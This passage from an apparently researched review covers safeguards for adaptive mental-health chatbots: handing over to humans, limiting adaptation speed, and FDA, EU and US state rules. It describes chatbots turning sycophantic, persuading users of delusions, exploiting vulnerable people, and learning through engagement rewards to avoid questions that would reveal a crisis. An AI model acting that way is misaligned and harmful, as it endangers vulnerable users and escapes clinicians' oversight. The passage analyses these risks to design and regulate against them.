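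Anderson and colleagues accept that measuring outcomes is difficult and could invade people's privacy. They reply that companies already optimise for engagement, which can also affect people's lives over the long term without anyone checking those effects. They want the follow-ups to be voluntary and to collect as little data as possible.

Someone also has to decide what counts as wellbeing, and each of the suggested outcomes can be a poor measure of it. People may regret a humiliating party more than a quiet evening at home, so a chatbot trained to reduce regret could advise an anxious person to stay in. A person whom the chatbot has persuaded of a delusion may feel no regret and report great clarity. The objective that Carroll and colleagues call final reward has this weakness, because it scores a system by the preferences a person ends up with, which the system can influence.

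Anderson and colleagues respond to the charge of paternalism by letting users choose a mode, see what it optimises and leave it. They concede that defaults and labels can still steer people. For vulnerable users, the freedom to leave may be the larger problem, because someone with OCD could switch from coach mode to concierge mode and get the reassurance they had asked not to be given. Delaying the switch might help, though it would bring back some of the paternalism.

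It is also unclear who would turn the mode on, since participants in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues chose the sycophantic chatbot most often. People who are very attached to an agreeable chatbot may be especially unlikely to give it up. Anderson and colleagues have not built or tested the mode, so nobody yet knows whether it would improve anyone's life.

### Handing over to a human

Most proposals rely on a human taking over in an emergency. In SAFE_DTx, if a patient reports suicidal thoughts or their mood falls below a set level, the system is allowed only to alert a clinician or caregiver. Rim reports no test of this rule. Anderson and colleagues prefer a gradual response. The chatbot first slows the conversation and names the pattern it has detected, such as repeated requests for reassurance or lost sleep, and only later suggests outside help.

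The studies described earlier tested parts of this process, with mixed results. Nearly all of StayWell's alerts were false, and the psychiatric interview chatbot still missed some emergencies. Staff supervised Therabot constantly, which would not be practical with millions of users. None of these studies compared people whose app could call in a human with people whose app could not, so they do not show how much harm escalation prevents.

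Even an accurate detector would produce mostly false alarms, because crises are rare. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves a crisis, and the detector catches 90% of crises and wrongly flags 1% of other conversations. In 100,000 conversations it would raise 90 correct alerts and 999 false ones, so about 8% of alerts would be real. A clinician who spent five minutes on each alert would need about 91 hours to review them all. False alarms can also harm patients, since someone who mentions dark thoughts and then gets a call from a stranger may not mention them again.

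Escalation can also create a bad incentive. If an alert ends the session and the system is rewarded for engagement, the system loses reward whenever it detects a crisis. RL could then teach it to avoid questions that would reveal one, much as the treatment system in Riachi and colleagues' example stopped ordering blood tests. Designers could prevent this by leaving escalated sessions out of training or by having a separate safety system ask those questions.

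### Slowing the adaptation

Designers can also limit how far or how fast a system changes. Rim would update SAFE_DTx's prediction model only offline, so that its behaviour could not shift suddenly during treatment. Language model training often includes a penalty for moving the new model far from a reference model, as in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*.

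Limiting how fast a system can adapt gives people time to notice a problem but doesn't change the behavior the system is moving toward. Suppose the anxiety app may change the probability of any message by at most five percentage points a week. If "stay in" messages earn the best ratings, the app can still increase their share from 20% to 80% in 12 weeks. A clinician who reviewed it every four weeks would see a shift of 20 points and could step in. Without a reviewer, the limit would only postpone the harm. The limit would also delay useful changes, such as sending fewer messages to someone who had begun to find them oppressive.

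Small changes in what a system does can add up to large changes in a patient, as in the diabetes simulation. A therapy app might therefore need to require a review when a patient's life has changed by more than a set amount, for instance if they have gone out half as often this month as last. No trial has compared different speeds of adaptation in a therapy app.

A limit on retraining would do little to restrain a chatbot that adapts through its memory and the conversation so far. Developers could instead cap the length of conversations, or regularly have a fresh copy of the model assess the user's claims without the history. Gemini's sceptical reply to Allan Brooks in a new conversation suggests that a fresh assessment might help, but that is only one case.

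### The rules in late 2026

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a condition. If the device keeps learning, the version patients use may soon differ from the one the FDA reviewed. To address this, the FDA lets the maker submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the planned changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and their likely effects (*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, FDA, 2025). If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission for each one.

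These plans can cover changes that the software makes by itself. The maker must state whether changes are automatic or manual and whether they apply to everyone or only to particular patients or sites, according to Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which describes an earlier version of the guidance. Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* adds that the plan should say how often updates may occur and that changes must stay within the device's intended use. For the anxiety app, a plan could specify which message probabilities may change, how much they may change each week, and which symptom scores would halt the process. The requirement for a plan is the closest existing rule to a limit on the speed of adaptation. However, it governs changes to the software, and an app can follow its plan exactly while optimising the wrong reward.

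The FDA's advisory committee on digital health discussed generative AI for mental health in November 2025. Its main example was a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression who were not in therapy. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the committee noted that the relationship between engagement, adherence, symptoms and clinical outcomes may not be well understood, which weakens any claim that heavy use is evidence of benefit. The committee also discussed overuse warnings, screen-time limits, a plan agreed in advance between patient and clinician in case symptoms worsen, and a one-tap button to call for help. It thought waiting lists might not be ideal comparison groups, a criticism that applies to Therabot's trial.

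The committee only advises the agency. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) states that the meeting did not focus on widely available generative AI tools. These include the chatbots most people consult. In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 2026, asks how the agency should handle such devices but proposes no change in policy. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the discussion paper raises the possibility of a chatbot becoming more directive as a conversation goes on. The discussion paper also asks about the dangers of escalating too rarely or too often, and how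 makers should detect changes in a model that another company supplies. For example, a therapy app built on GPT-4o in April 2025 could have become sycophantic without its maker changing anything.

One idea in the paper is to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, such as regular retesting and having clinicians read samples of conversations. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026), a specialist in device regulation, points out that current rules require new checks after a design change, but these devices may drift without a distinct one. She writes that the FDA has been reluctant to accept this trade in practice, and that some of the monitoring may need new legal powers. The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

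The European Union's AI Act deals more directly with vulnerable people. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation, if this materially distorts their behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban covers systems that have this effect as well as those designed to have it, which matters for RL because a system can learn to exploit people without anyone intending it. A long-term mental disorder can count as a disability, but a passing craving or ordinary gullibility may not. According to the act's introduction, the ban should not affect lawful psychological treatment, so therapists can still use AI to change how patients behave.

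The act also bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and requires organisations that use it elsewhere to tell the people exposed to it. It defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. Keerthana and Gupta's system would meet this definition if it judged emotions from tone of voice, but probably not if it used only the wording of messages, although both estimates would serve the same purpose.

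Several US states have passed their own laws on AI in mental health. Covington's *FDA to Convene Advisory Committee Meeting on GenAI Mental Health Devices* (2025) names Illinois among the states paying attention to the subject. Illinois's law, passed in August 2025, forbids companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides the therapy. Professionals may use AI for administrative work but may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients, make treatment decisions on its own or detect clients' emotions. This would rule out Therabot and most other adaptive therapy chatbots as independent therapists. The law largely does not cover general assistants that make no claim to offer therapy, even if people use them for that.

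New York and California require companies that operate companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York also requires regular reminders that the user is not talking to a human, and California requires reminders to take a break for users the company knows to be minors. An early draft of California's law would also have required companies to take steps to stop their chatbots from encouraging more use or rewarding users at unpredictable intervals. Legislators removed that requirement before passing the law in 2025, so the law does not prevent a company from training a companion chatbot to maximise the time people spend with it.
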